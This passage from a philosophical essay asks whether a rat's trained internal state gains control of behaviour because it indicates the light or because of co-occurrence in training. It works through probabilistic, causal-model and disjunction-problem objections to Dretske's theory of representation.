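| Scarantino | None, and a fall in probability also counts, but always relative to background data | The information that the condition is more probable than before |

In later work Millikan also required the condition to be present on the occasion itself. Scarantino objects with an invented example in which measles and flu each have a probability of 0.1, and fever raises the probability of measles to 0.99 but that of flu only to 0.1001. On Millikan's view, if the patient turns out to have flu, the fever was a sign of flu and not of measles. Scarantino thinks this makes the strength of the correlation irrelevant. That is a fair complaint if information is supposed to explain learning, since a rat's learning can't separate true alarms from false ones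 in this way.

Millikan's requirement of past influence has a different problem. If C carries information only because its correlation with the light has already influenced learning, we can't explain that learning by saying that C carried information. Slater made the same argument about defining signs by what animals learn. Shea's definition avoids this problem.

### False alarms that pay

How reliable a state must be for training to recruit it depends on what is at stake, and a state that is usually wrong can be reliable enough. Suppose that when an animal's C occurs, a predator is present one time in ten. Fleeing does the animal 5 units of harm, and being caught does 100. For simplicity, assume that fleeing always works and that a predator always catches an animal that stays.

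- Average cost of fleeing when C occurs: 5
- Average cost of staying when C occurs: 0.1 × 100 = 10

So the animal should flee, even though nine alarms in ten are false. With these losses, fleeing is better than staying whenever the probability of a predator is above 5/100, or 0.05.

High reliability isn't enough either. Suppose a beetle is nearby nine out of ten times that another state occurs. If chasing a beetle uses 5 units of energy and eating one provides 5, the average gain from a chase is 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5. The animal should ignore this state, even though it is right far more often than the predator alarm.

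The rise in probability matters as well. If a predator were present one time in ten whether or not C occurred, the animal would do best to flee every time, and C would be useless to it. If the probability without C is instead 0.01, staying loses the animal only 1 unit on average, so it should flee when C occurs and stay when it doesn't. C is worth connecting to flight only if the probability of a predator is above 0.05 with C and below 0.05 without it. A rise from 0.04 to 0.06 therefore gives the animal a reason to flee, but a fourfold rise from 0.01 to 0.04 does not.

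Animals can learn from signs this weak, as Rescorla's experiment with tones and shocks showed.

Philosophers know this as the "better safe than sorry" argument. Bence Nanay generalises it with Godfrey-Smith's distinction between Cartesian and Jamesian reliability. A state has Cartesian reliability if it seldom occurs without the condition, and Jamesian reliability if it is seldom absent when the condition holds. An animal often has to give up some of one to get more of the other, and with the predator alarm it gives up a lot of Cartesian reliability. Nanay still thinks natural selection favours correct representations when they directly guide an action.

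The false-alarm case is awkward for any theory that explains representation by combining a reliable correlation with a function. Godfrey-Smith argued in 1992 that Dretske's attempt to combine them fails. In the predator case, the state acquires the function of triggering flight partly because being caught is so harmful, and it can have that function while being wrong nine times in ten. Dretske can allow for this if he requires only that the state raise the probability that a predator is present. He must then accept that which states training recruits depends on the rewards and punishments as well as on what the states indicate. That shouldn't trouble him, because he always gave R a part in the explanation.

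Stegmann uses a similar case to ask whether such a sign justifies an inference. If A raises the probability of B from 5 to 45 per cent, an animal that predicts B whenever A occurs will be wrong 55 per cent of the time, so we can't justify its predictions by saying that they usually come true. Stegmann answers that A still gives the prediction some support because it makes B more likely. This is a sensible answer about justification, but a rat's predictions don't have to be justified for it to learn.

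### Which occasions count

A probability depends on which occasions we count, and philosophers call the problem of choosing them the reference-class problem. Millikan's example is a marine bacterium with internal magnets. In the northern hemisphere, a bacterium that follows the earth's magnetic field north swims down towards water with less oxygen. In the southern hemisphere, the water with less oxygen lies to the south. If we count only the northern hemisphere, the probability that there is less oxygen to the north when a magnet points north is close to one. If we count equal numbers of bacteria from both hemispheres, it is about one half. We could also count only a star-shaped patch of ocean around a single bacterium and get another figure. Millikan concluded that Shea's definition doesn't pick out anything definite until we say which class to use.

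The same problem arises for the rat. Suppose C occurs 20 times in the box, always with the lamp on, and 180 times in the rat's home cage, when a keeper comes round with a torch. The probability that the lamp is on, given C, is 1 in the box but 0.1 across both places. Restricting the class to normal conditions, an idea that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Dennis Stampe in 1977, doesn't help much, because torches are normal in the home cage.

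In 2013, Millikan proposed counting the cases that the animal or its species has sampled. For the rat's pressing, these are the trials in the box, since the home cage has no bar. This seems right for explaining learning, because occasions that the rat never experienced can't have changed its brain. But it brings weakened indication very close to the critics' position. If the probability of light given C is just how often the light was on when C occurred in training, then saying that C carried information about the light is a way of citing the training statistics.

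Shea can resist this, because he takes the probabilities to be objective chances, which can differ from frequencies. But if Morse and Skinner were right about their superstitious pigeons, the birds learned from when food happened to come, not from the chances. A chance affects what an animal learns by affecting what happens to it. Similarly, a loaded die may explain why a gambler threw ten sixes, but the winnings depend on the sixes. The gambler would have won just as much with a fair die that happened to give the same throws.

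Scarantino solves the problem differently, by making information relative to background data. Whether a sign is informative for an animal depends on the data available to the animal, just as a car has a definite speed relative to an observer. This needn't make information subjective. Dretske himself remarked in 1988 that weight isn't subjective just because people weigh less on the moon.

But Scarantino's solution creates a problem for Dretske, who wanted to explain how minds arise from information. On one of the two interpretations that Scarantino favours, a probability is the degree of belief that the data make rational, and Scarantino accepts that information then depends on minds. The problem is smaller if the background data can be facts that nobody knows, which the definition allows. To explain what an actual animal does, however, Scarantino uses the data that the animal has, which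 for a rat in a box are again its training trials.

### Learning from one occasion

Animals sometimes learn from a single experience. A rat that falls ill after eating a new food once will avoid that food afterwards. Stegmann argues that probabilistic theories can't describe this as learning from information, at least if probabilities are frequencies, because the food and the illness have occurred together only once. Yet psychologists say that animals get information from single experiences. We also can't say that the food had a physical tendency to make the rat ill, because in a 1964 experiment by Haley and Snyder, X-rays caused the illness and the rats still avoided the food.

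Millikan raises a related objection with the example of a fizzing bomb, which carries information about an explosion even if there has never been another bomb like it. Scarantino replies that probabilities needn't be frequencies. The fizzing makes it rational to be more confident of an explosion, given what else one knows, and that is enough for a correlation in his sense.

One-trial learning in the rat is compatible with learning from frequencies. Suppose a rat has eaten other foods a thousand times without falling ill, then eats a new food once and falls ill. Illness has followed the new food one time out of one and other foods zero times out of a thousand. The contingency, which is the difference between these two frequencies, is 1, although the first frequency rests on a single meal. One-trial learning is harder to reconcile with the idea that animals learn only from correlations that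 persist for a reason, because the X-rayed rats learned without any such correlation between food and illness.

One-trial learning, like the taste aversions that Domjan and Miller produced, is a problem for theories that require food to carry information about illness. But it doesn't refute a weakened premise 4, which concerns only the link between the taste and the state it sets off.

### Usefulness to the animal

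Stegmann also objects that too many things raise each other's probability. A vervet monkey's eagle alarm makes it more likely that an eagle is coming, that something with two eyes is coming, and that other monkeys will run into the bushes. Researchers say the call carries information about eagles and don't mention the rest. Stegmann thinks they are often describing what the call makes other monkeys represent, not everything it makes more probable. Scarantino can accept this, since in his view scientists who talk about information sometimes mean representation, which needs a rise in probability and something more.

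That something more might be usefulness. According to *Teleosemantics and Animal Communication* (forthcoming in *Análisis Filosófico*), Millikan holds that a signal represents the conditions in which the receiver's response brings about the benefits it is supposed to produce. For the eagle alarm, those conditions include flying predators but not two-eyed things in general. In *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao define a "functional content" that also goes beyond bare information. It depends on how much each state of the world helps to keep senders and receivers using the signal as they do.

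Usefulness helps explain which correlations animals exploit. A rat that has just eaten has little use for a sign that food is available, however good it is. But the critics already accept that food had to follow presses made during C. If usefulness means that responding to C brought rewards, they can agree that C was useful and still hold that correlation explains the learning.

A state can also carry information without having an effect. In *Signals that make a difference*, Calcott, Pocheville and Griffiths (2020) find a tension in Brian Skyrms's influential probabilistic theory of signals. They argue that his measure captures the information signals carry, but not how information flows through a network, which depends on what causes what. Before training, the rat's C may carry as much information about the light as it ever will, but it has no effect on pressing. So the amount of information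 can't by itself explain why C comes to control pressing, and a full explanation also has to mention the rewards that made C a cause.

### A reason for the correlation

The remaining candidate is the reason C and the light keep occurring together. Dretske's 1988 definition required such a reason, and that requirement does distinguish indication from correlation.

Scarantino thinks that accidental correlations carry information too. Suppose every coin in the philosopher Nelson Goodman's pocket happens to be silver. If you know this, learning that a certain coin is in the pocket lets you infer that it is silver. But a copper coin wouldn't turn silver if Goodman pocketed it, and the next coin he adds may well be copper. Scarantino says these limits affect whether we can rely on the information, not whether it is information. But the example works only because you already know that all the coins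 in the pocket are silver. An animal that had to learn this by trial and error would first have to encounter a run of silver ones.

Stegmann argues that an animal that experiences a correlation between two events and benefits from responding will acquire the response, whether or not anything explains why the events go together. Stegmann's explanation of a learned response to a tone therefore includes no reason for the correlation. The animal acquired the response because the tone raised the probability of a shock, the shock was surprising, and the tone was the kind of signal that the animal readily connects with shock. The acquired response then explains what the animal does when the tone next sounds. This resembles Dretske's division between structuring and triggering causes, but with a rise in probability in place of indication.

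Shea excluded accidental correlations because he thought they explain nothing. That seems too strong given the superstitious pigeons, but a reason for the correlation does help to explain why long training succeeds. Suppose C and the light each occur on 20 per cent of trials, independently. They match on a given trial if both occur or neither does, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. The probability that they match on all 100 trials is 0.68¹⁰⁰, or about one in 56 million billion. When a rat's C matches the light that often, we can be confident that something connects them, and the connection explains why the rat's training was so regular.

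Why C matched the light also matters after training. If C matched it on Monday only by luck, it will probably stop matching on Thursday, and the rat will press in the dark and miss many of the flashes. If the rat's eyes and nerves produced the match, its presses will keep earning food as long as its eyes and the wiring of the box stay the same.

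## Whether mere co-occurrence in training does the causal work

A rat whose C matches the light by luck learns to press just as a rat with good eyes does. So perhaps the matching alone explains the learning, whatever produced it. Hofmann and Schulte (2014), in *The structuring causes of behavior*, defend a conclusion of this kind. Dretske held that what C means is a structuring cause of the rat's behaviour, and they argue against him in three steps:

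1. If facts about meaning are structuring causes, Dretske has to divide meanings so finely that the result is deeply counterintuitive.
2. Even these finely divided meanings can't do the job. Facts about information, which help to make up the meanings, are better candidates.
3. The real structuring causes are not facts about information but facts of co-instantiation, meaning facts about which conditions occurred together.

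Only the last step threatens premise 4, the claim that training gave C control over pressing because C indicated the light. The other two steps threaten Dretske's further claim that C's meaning explains what the rat does.

### From meaning to information

Suppose two rats are in boxes with the same kind of lamp. When the light is on, one gets food for pressing a bar and the other for pulling a chain. We would ordinarily say that C means the same thing in both rats, that the light is on. But if C's meaning is supposed to explain why C causes pressing in one rat, it's awkward that C causes pulling in the other with the same meaning. Dretske could divide the meanings more finely, tying one to pressing and the other to pulling. But then C would acquire a new meaning whenever a rat learned a new response to the light, which is hard to believe.

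Dretske can avoid this by claiming that meaning explains less. C's relation to the light helps explain why the light state, rather than the tone state, came to control pressing. The wiring between the bar and the dispenser explains why the light state came to control pressing rather than pulling. The two rats can then share a meaning. This seems a small concession, since Fred's belief about the beer also explains his walk to the kitchen only together with his wish for a beer.

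The second step is harder to reject. Ludwig gave an earlier version of it when he objected that C acquires its function too late to explain why C causes M. That leaves only C's earlier indication of the light to explain how C came to control M.

If that is right, Dretske has not solved the problem of how something mental could be a cause *qua* mental, that is, because it is mental (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Mental Causation*). One possible solution is to make meaning depend partly on what is inside the head, where it could have effects today. Noordhof proposed something like this in 1996, under the name "partial supervenience". Dretske replied that one of the defects Noordhof found in his account was real, and that he had known about it when he wrote the book, but he denied that partial supervenience gave a better theory.

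Premise 4 still holds after the second step because it is already about information. It would not hold after the third, and Hofmann and Schulte were not the first to take that step. An earlier critic argued that the notion of function Dretske used, but never explicitly defined, didn't fit the data from operant conditioning. The critic thought Dretske could repair the notion by appealing to the changes that learning produces in the brain, but concluded that explaining behaviour requires only facts about which conditions in the world occur with a neural circuit's activity and which movement follows.

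The critic added that the animal's goals help to pick out the relevant conditions. Something like this is needed because C occurs together with many things. If a fan hums whenever the lamp is on, C occurs with the humming as regularly as with the light. A hungry rat's interest in food at least rules out conditions unrelated to getting food.

### A light that a coin controls

Suppose an experimenter tosses a fair coin before each trial and turns the lamp on for heads. A separate machine, with no connection to the coin, determines whether a press will bring food. The chance that the lamp and the machine match on a given trial, with the light on and food available or the light off and food unavailable, is one half. The chance that they match on 20 trials running is

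(1/2)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576

or about one in a million. Imagine that this happens to one rat. Every press it makes in the light brings food, and no press in the dark does.

Suppose a second rat is trained in Stich's box, where one switch controls both the light and the food, with the same sequence of lit and dark trials as the first. If the two rats were alike at the start and behave alike during training, they end up with the same wiring, because everything that reached them was the same. But the first rat's coin-switched light indicated nothing about food, since it would have come on just as often if the machine had withheld food throughout.

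*Nomic dependencies & contrary-to-fact conditionals* discusses a similar coincidence that Dretske used in 1981, in which all of Herman's children happen to have measles. Alice is one of his children, but Dretske did not think this fact carries the information that she has measles, since having Herman as a father does not give a child measles. But someone who had met several of the children might well come to expect measles in the next one. Morse and Skinner's pigeons, whose pecking changed with an accidental stimulus, did learn from coincidences, though from much shorter runs of them.

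The coin breaks the reward link between the light and the food but leaves the sensory link intact. C depended on the light as much in this rat as in the rat in Stich's box, so premise 4 could be true of both. The example instead refutes the claim that C gains control only if it indicates that a press will bring food.

To challenge premise 4, we have to break the sensory link instead. Suppose a blind rat is in Stich's box, and an electrode sets off its C whenever a coin lands heads. By luck, over 20 trials, C occurs every time the light is on and never when it is off. The light and the food share a switch, so pressing during C always brings food, and C comes to control pressing. But C would have occurred on the same trials even if the lamp had been broken, so it did not indicate the light, and premise 4 is false of this rat. Walters and Byrne came close to this case when they injected current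 into a slug's sensory neurons, but they arranged the pairings deliberately.

A fourth box breaks both links. One coin controls the lamp, another controls the electrode in a blind rat, and a separate machine controls the food. C happens to match the food on all 20 trials, but the light matches it on only 10.

| Rat | C indicated the light | Light indicated food | Trials on which C matched the light | Trials on which C matched the food |
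|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rat | Yes | Yes | 20 | 20 |
| Coin controls the light | Yes | No | 20 | 20 |
| Coin controls C | No | Yes | 20 | 20 |
| Separate coins control the light and C | No | No | 10 | 20 |

If learning depends only on what happens in the rat, C should gain the same control in all four.

### How far the argument goes

The rat with two coins is a problem for Hofmann and Schulte as well as for Dretske. If we reject indication because a rat can learn without it, we should also reject C's co-instantiation with the light, because this rat learned without that too. It only needed to get food after presses made during C and not after other presses. But an experimenter could replace the food with a signal delivered straight to the rat's brain, so co-instantiation with food would be unnecessary too. Continuing this way would leave us with an explanation that mentions events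 at the rat's synapses but not the light or the food.

The fact that a rat could learn without indication doesn't show that indication plays no part in learning when it is present. People can get to work without a bus, but the bus may still be why Fred got there this morning. Hofmann and Schulte need some reason to conclude that co-instantiation alone explains the learning.

Co-occurrence in training, rather than indication, plausibly explains the learned response, because C and the light actually co-occurred, whereas indication depends partly on what would have happened otherwise. C indicated the light partly because C would not have occurred if the lamp had been off. It's hard to see how a trial that never took place could change a synapse. Dretske's 2004 paper describes structuring causes as events that cause a triggering cause to produce its effect, and what would have happened on such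 a trial is not an event.

Dretske can reply that such facts depend on something actual. A glass would break if you dropped it because of how its molecules are arranged, and that arrangement helps cause it to break when you do drop it. Similarly, the ordinary rat's C would not occur without the light because a path runs from the eye to C and nothing else in the box sets C off. That path carried a signal on every lit trial. If indication helps to explain the rat's learning, it does so through the path, so trials that never happened don't have to affect anything.

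"Co-instantiation" also needs to cover more than the times when two things occurred together. The faulty dispenser example showed that to explain what a rat learned, we also need the trials on which C and food occurred separately and those on which neither occurred. Kamin's results on blocking mean that we need the order of the trials too. The defensible version of step three is that the structuring cause is the whole sequence of events the rat experienced. This sequence still consists of actual events and does not include facts about what any state indicated.

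### Why the record came out as it did

Dretske's most natural reply is that indication explains the co-occurrence in training, because a run as long as the ordinary rat's would otherwise be an extraordinary coincidence.

*It Is What You Think* applies the point about coins in a vending machine to a $20 bill, which a shop accepts because of how it looks. But people accept bills with that look because nearly all of them have been genuine. If half of them had turned out to be worthless, shops would have stopped taking them. The genuineness of past bills helps explain the cashier's habit, even though a bill's genuineness doesn't affect the cashier's eyes. C's relation to the light may likewise explain a rat's habit without directly affecting any synapse.

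This reply assumes that if indication produced the co-occurrences, and the co-occurrences produced the wiring, then indication helped to produce the wiring. That kind of reasoning sometimes fails. In *Mental Causation by Causal Modelling*, Kroedel (2019) describes a case where lightning sets a house on fire and triggers the sprinklers, which keep the house from burning down. Yet it's doubtful that the lightning caused the house not to burn down, since the house would also have survived without the lightning. So we have to check directly whether the rat's wiring depended on C's relation to the light.

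### Changing the link

Kroedel represents questions like this with causal models, which consist of variables and equations that show how each variable depends on others. To find out what would have happened if a variable had been different, we replace its equation with the value we want and work out the rest. A simple model of the blind rat and the ordinary rat, both in Stich's box, has four variables:

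- E is 1 if C depends on the light, and 0 if a coin controls C.
- X is 1 if the coin tosses happen to match the light on all 20 trials, and 0 otherwise.
- A is 1 if C matches the light on all 20 trials, and 0 otherwise.
- W is 1 if C gains control of pressing, and 0 otherwise.

For simplicity, suppose that the rat learns only if the match is perfect. Then there are two equations:

- A = 1 if E = 1 or X = 1, and otherwise A = 0
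- W = A

For the ordinary rat, E is 1. Suppose an experimenter also tossed a coin on every trial without using it, and the tosses did not match the light, so X is 0. Then A and W are both 1, and setting E to 0 changes both to 0. The rat's wiring therefore depended on C's relation to the light, unlike the house's survival, which did not depend on the lightning. Kroedel takes such dependence to be enough for causation. For the lucky blind rat, E is 0 and X is 1, and setting E to 1 does not change W.

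This answers Hofmann and Schulte if they mean that C's relation to the light plays no part in causing the wiring, since in an ordinary rat it does. But the model also partly supports them, because if we set E to 0 in the ordinary rat while keeping A at 1, W stays at 1. C's relation to the light matters only because it produces the co-occurrences, which produce the wiring whatever their source.

Indication is also what an experimenter would try to change in order to change the result in many animals. Suppose 1,000 rats have their C's driven by the light and another 1,000 have them driven by coins, with 20 trials each. All of the first group should learn. In the second, the expected number with a perfect match is about 0.001. Even if a match on 15 of the 20 trials were enough for learning, the calculation would be

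(15,504 + 4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1)/1,048,576 ≈ 0.021

so only about 21 of the 1,000 would learn. The numbers on top count the ways of getting 15, 16 and so on up to 20 matches.

Dretske has to be careful about relying on groups of animals. A critic could turn his comparison of the moths with the club for tall people against him, and say that indication explains why most trained rats press but not why this one does. But the club is a poor comparison for the rats. Alice would have been just as tall if the club had admitted everybody, whereas an ordinary rat would almost certainly not have learned if a coin toss had controlled its C. The causal model is about a single rat, so the dependence holds for individuals too.

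A more serious problem is that replacing the eye with a coin changes too many things at once. It removes strict indication, but it also removes the contingency of light on C. To test strict indication alone, we should change C as little as possible. Suppose we leave the eye connected and add a faulty nerve cell that sets off C on one dark trial in a thousand. By the standard of Dretske's squirrels, C no longer indicates the light. If 10 of the 20 training trials are dark, the chance that C never occurs on any of them is

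0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.990

About 99 in 100 rats with the faulty cell would have exactly the same training as rats without it. What rats learn therefore changes a great deal when C's dependence on the light is changed, but hardly at all when only strict indication is. The intervention reply thus supports the weaker version of premise 4, which says that training gave C control because the light made C much more likely.

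### The right level of description

Someone could accept all this and still ask which description of the cause is best. The philosopher Stephen Yablo argued that a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning roughly that it should include what made the difference and nothing else. In the lift example, the passengers' weighing more than 600 kilograms is a better candidate for the cause of the alarm than their weighing 612 kilograms.

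Defenders of Dretske might hope to use proportionality against co-instantiation. A list of exactly what happened on each of the 20 trials is like the passengers' exact weight, because the rat would have learned from many other lists. If 15 matches are enough, 21,700 of the 1,048,576 possible sequences of matches and mismatches would have produced learning. Indication seems to be the more general fact, of which the actual list is one example.

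But indication fails the same test. It isn't necessary, since the blind rat's C came to control pressing without it, and the C with a faulty nerve cell would do the same in nearly every rat. It also isn't sufficient, because C could indicate the light perfectly in a rat that never had a training trial. The proportional cause seems to be that food followed presses during C much more often than it followed other presses, in an order that allowed the rat to learn. That covers all four rats in the table, including the one whose C matched the light only half the time.

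Strandin's *Specificity and Redundant Causation* treats causes as facts that can be more or less specific, which suits this comparison. *Patterns, Information, and Causation* (2017) suits it even better because it treats causes as patterns that can each tolerate a certain amount of noise. A run of training trials with one false alarm is then an instance of the same pattern as a run with none. Proportionality favours such a pattern, which is less specific than a list of co-instantiations but still closer to Hofmann and Schulte's position than to Dretske's.

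Kroedel's ladder example suggests how much weight to give this result. Someone holds an aluminium ladder against a power line and gets an electric shock. The ladder is both opaque and conductive, and the microscopic features responsible for the two properties overlap, but its opacity is irrelevant to the shock. Indication seems more like being made of aluminium than like opacity, though Hofmann and Schulte might say that it merely accompanies the property that causes the effect, as opacity does. A copper ladder would also have given a shock, so "it was conductive" is the more proportional explanation. But the ladder was conductive because it was made of aluminium, so the aluminium is still relevant. Similarly, the co-occurrences happened because C depends on the light, so that dependence is relevant too.

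The problem is harder when two facts can never occur separately. Marshall (2022), in *The Dual Detector Argument against the Modal Theory*, discusses Elliott Sober's machine, which is supposed to respond to a shape's having three angles and not to its having three sides, although every triangle has both. Marshall argues that the example doesn't show that these are different facts. Hofmann and Schulte don't need to settle that dispute, because cases involving coins and electrodes can separate indication from co-instantiation.

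Dretske's later work moved some way towards a statistical cause. *The explanatory role of information* (Dennett, Dretske and colleagues, 1994) proposes using mutual information to give meaning a role in explaining how a control system behaves. Whether this helps depends on how we calculate it. In the rat with the coin-switched light, suppose the light was on for 10 of the 20 trials. The light carried 1 bit of information about food, the most it could carry, if we calculate from what happened on those trials, but none if we calculate from the underlying chances. The rat learned from what happened, so only the first figure could explain its learning, and that figure would be the same if the light had been dependable.

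### Whether pressing keeps paying

A chance match between the light and food is no more likely to last beyond training than a chance match between C and the light. After training, the rat with the coin-switched light will miss about half the food, while the rat in Stich's box will get all of it.

Dretske can say that indication explains this difference, which Monday's record can't explain because it was the same for both rats.

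*Representation in Cognitive Science* (Shea 2018) puts success of this kind at the centre of its account of representation. In one example, a primate is rewarded for choosing whichever of two collections has more objects. Each collection has a "register" in the parietal cortex, a population of neurons whose activity varies with number, and training disposes the animal to pick the collection whose register is more active. The animal succeeds because each register correlates with the number of objects in its collection, although we could also describe the whole process in terms of which neurons cause which others to fire. When a register misrepresents the number, that explains why the animal chooses the smaller collection.

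This seems a good reason to care what internal states carry information about, but it changes the question. Hofmann and Schulte ask what made C a cause of pressing, and the reply explains why pressing is useful now that C causes it. Similarly, if a locksmith mistakenly cuts a key that happens to fit my neighbour's door, the shape of the lock explains why the key opens the door, but not why the locksmith cut it that way.

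The two questions overlap if the rat keeps learning. After a month in Stich's box, a rat has had many more rewarded presses since Monday, and these help to explain why C still causes pressing. In the box with the coin, the Rescorla–Wagner rule predicts that the light's strength will eventually fall towards zero, so C's special control over pressing will fade. C's continued dependence on a useful light then helps to explain why the connection has lasted, but it does so, as it did on Monday, by producing further co-occurrences of C, pressing and food.

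## Which condition the trained state is about

In every box so far, F has been the light. But C occurs together with many other conditions, and if training gave C control of pressing because of what C indicated, we should be able to say which condition that was. Dretske also needs an answer for his account of error. When a stray reflection sets off C in the dark, C misrepresents if it represents that the lamp is on, but not if it represents brightness of any kind. Any account of a state's content, or what it represents, has to leave room for mistakes because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* points out, we judge beliefs true or false and perceptions accurate or illusory by their content.

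### One switch and many conditions

Stich lists what C indicates in his box besides the light. As the box is wired, C occurs only when the lab has electricity, the city's power grid is working and the experimenter is in the lab. Switch A, which the experimenter closes by hand, and switch B, which connects the bar to the dispenser, must also be closed, so that pressing the bar would produce a piece of Rat Chow, and therefore some food. Stich thinks C clearly does not have the job of indicating the state of the power grid. But he has no idea how to decide whether its job is to indicate the light, the Rat Chow or the food, and he complains that Dretske never analysed the notion of a function.

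This also happens outside laboratories. In Stich's example, a dog named Fido hides in the basement when he hears his master Clyde fumbling with the door lock, because Clyde both fumbles with the lock and beats Fido when he is drunk. Fido's C indicates a certain sound, a man fumbling with a lock, a drunk master, and a beating if Fido stays where he is.

Dretske argues in *Explaining Behavior* that C represents F if training recruited C because it indicated F. In a passage that Lockery and Stich quote, he grants that C also indicates other conditions, such as G and H, but holds that only its relation to F explains why it causes M. Indicating F then becomes C's function, so C represents F, not G or H.

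We can try this on the box by changing one condition at a time and asking whether the rat would still have learned. The rat would have learned just as well if the lab had run on its own generator, so C's relation to the city's grid doesn't explain the learning. The rat would also have learned with a timer in place of the experimenter, or with two separate switches in place of switch A, and probably just as well with cheese in place of Rat Chow.

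That leaves the light and the fact that pressing will bring food. The method favours "pressing will bring food" over "the light is on", which is probably not the result Dretske wanted. If C had gone with the light as before, but food had not, the rat would not have learned to press. It would still have learned if C had gone with the food but not with the light, like the blind rat whose coin-driven C happened to match the food.

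### Noxious monarchs and harmless viceroys

Monarchs taste foul because they store a substance from the milkweed they eat. Viceroys mimic monarchs but don't store the substance. Lockery and Stich imagine a bird that has learned to avoid monarchs after eating several. It has also eaten a viceroy or two, and one monarch that had stored none of the substance. The bird now avoids viceroys too. Its C could represent noxious monarchs, all monarchs, or both monarchs and viceroys.

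Suppose the bird ate ten of these butterflies, and C occurred with all ten. Seven were noxious monarchs, one was a harmless monarch and two were viceroys.

| Possible content | Share of C's occurrences that fit it | Share of those butterflies that tasted foul | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noxious monarch | 7/10 | 7/7 | 0.7 |
| Monarch | 8/10 | 7/8 | 0.7 |
| Monarch or viceroy | 10/10 | 7/10 | 0.7 |

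The product is the same in each row because it is the proportion of C's occurrences that were followed by a foul taste. A narrower condition predicts the taste better, but C is a less reliable sign of that condition. What the bird learned depends on how often the taste followed C, so the statistics of its training don't determine which row to choose.

Lockery and Stich take Dretske to hold that the bird's trained state, C, is about noxious monarchs, since only these punished the bird. But his own standard for indication seems to rule this out. According to Richardson, Dretske required perfect reliability in his 1990 reply to Stich, so a state indicates monarchs only where there is no chance of confusing them with viceroys. By this standard, C indicates only that a monarch or a viceroy is present, so training can't have recruited it for indicating monarchs. If C therefore represents monarchs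 or viceroys, it is correct when the bird avoids a viceroy, so it is hard to say that viceroys fool birds.

Richardson objects that the wind may blow a viceroy into a region that had none, so "perfect" presumably means that such confusions are rare enough to ignore. Dretske admitted he had no principled way to say how rare they must be, but thought many areas of philosophy have the same problem.

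A looser standard of indication doesn't help us choose among the three conditions. In *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, Sober, Shapiro and Roche examine a theory on which a belief has a certain content if the two are positively correlated. This theory allows for error. They also describe circumstances in which natural selection favours a belief that X over a belief that X or Y. But the bird's C correlates positively with the condition in every row of the table, so we would need something besides correlation to pick one.

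### Flashes that bring no food

Lockery and Stich object to the answer "noxious monarchs" by returning to their box that rewards presses on only some flashes. The rewarded flashes correspond to the noxious monarchs, so Dretske would have to say that C represents only those flashes. On that view, if 80 of 100 flashes bring food and the rat presses on all 100, C is wrong 20 times. Lockery and Stich think any coherent theory should say instead that the rat has learned about the light, including every flash. Otherwise, they argue, we can't explain why the rat keeps pressing on flashes that bring no food.

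This last claim seems too strong. A hunter who takes a decoy for a duck shoots at it because of the mistake. Dretske could similarly say that the rat presses on the other 20 flashes because C misrepresents them as rewarded. But this explanation becomes less believable as rewards or punishments become rarer. Some of Rescorla's rats feared a tone although shocks came during only about one tone in ten. Dretske would have to say that they were wrong about nine times in ten, even though their fear was reasonable.

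Dretske might do better to say that C represents that a press will *probably* bring food. Then C is right on all 100 flashes and wrong when a reflection sets it off, which is how most of us would describe the case. But this doesn't work for the butterflies. A viceroy will probably taste foul if we group it with all the butterflies that look like it, but not if we group it only with other viceroys.

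Lockery and Stich also argue that C must represent all the flashes because the mechanism that triggers C can't tell them apart. But as they point out, the bird's mechanism can't tell monarchs from viceroys either. If C represents everything its mechanism fails to distinguish, then C represents whatever triggers it and can never be wrong.

If dogs set off a state, and distant foxes do too, we need a reason to say that the state means "dog" and not "dog or fox". Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, a name that comes from Jerry Fodor's work in the 1980s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no solution has won general agreement.

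The disjunction problem is less serious for premise 4, the claim that training gave C its control because C indicated F, than for the claim that C came to represent F. Training could have recruited C because of its relations to several conditions, and an explanation can mention all of them. Lockery and Stich explain the bird's behaviour this way. The bird has a state that indicates both noxious monarchs and harmless viceroys, and a neural mechanism makes such a state trigger avoidance. They leave open whether a science of animal behaviour also needs representation. Dretske's account does need it, so he has to choose one condition. Critics who explain the learning by the training statistics have the advantage of not having to choose.

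### When the signals keep changing

Dretske had already tried to solve part of the problem in *Misrepresentation* (1986), using the example of bacteria that follow the earth's magnetic field away from oxygen. If we hold a bar magnet near a northern bacterium, we can lead it up into oxygen-rich surface water, where it dies. Its internal magnets misrepresent the direction of oxygen-free water if that is what they represent, but there is no error if they represent the direction of the surrounding magnetic field. Dretske worried that we could explain away any apparent error in this way, by saying that the internal state represents a condition closer to the organism.

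He concluded that a bacterium is too simple to have a clear capacity for misrepresentation, but he thought that an animal that learns can have one. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. C makes an animal avoid a harmful condition F. At first, one stimulus at the animal's senses, s₁, sets off C.
2. If another stimulus, s₂, can also set off C, then C does not indicate s₁, since C can occur without it.
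3. C may still indicate "s₁ or s₂". But learning can add s₃, s₄ and so on, so no fixed list of stimuli goes with C throughout the animal's life.
4. Each new stimulus comes to set off C because it is a sign of F, so C continues to indicate F.
5. Therefore, if C has a single function that lasts, its function is to indicate F.

Slater objected to steps 3 and 4. Step 3 might mean that the list of stimuli *could* change or that it *has* changed. A bird that can learn new signs of a foul taste may live where there is only one, and never learn another. Its list has stayed the same, so C could have the function of indicating the one stimulus on it. Dretske can't easily reply that the list could have changed, because he let the meaning of a ringing doorbell depend on what actually happens in the neighbourhood.

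Her objection to step 4 is more serious. The step holds only for what she called a Perfect Learner, which never learns anything false, and real animals sometimes do. Suppose a bird pecks at an orange leaf, happens to fall ill, and then avoids orange leaves. If the leaves now set off the same C as the butterflies, C no longer occurs only with noxious things. Slater considered the reply that such animals still learn correctly from what has occurred together "in their experience". She answered that if this phrase refers to how the animal represents the world, Dretske is assuming what he wants to explain.

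Dretske could say instead that *most* of the stimuli that set off C are signs of F. This seems the best fix, since an occasional orange leaf would make no difference. But F would then be only the condition that correlates best with C over the animal's life, which is closer to his critics' view than to his own.

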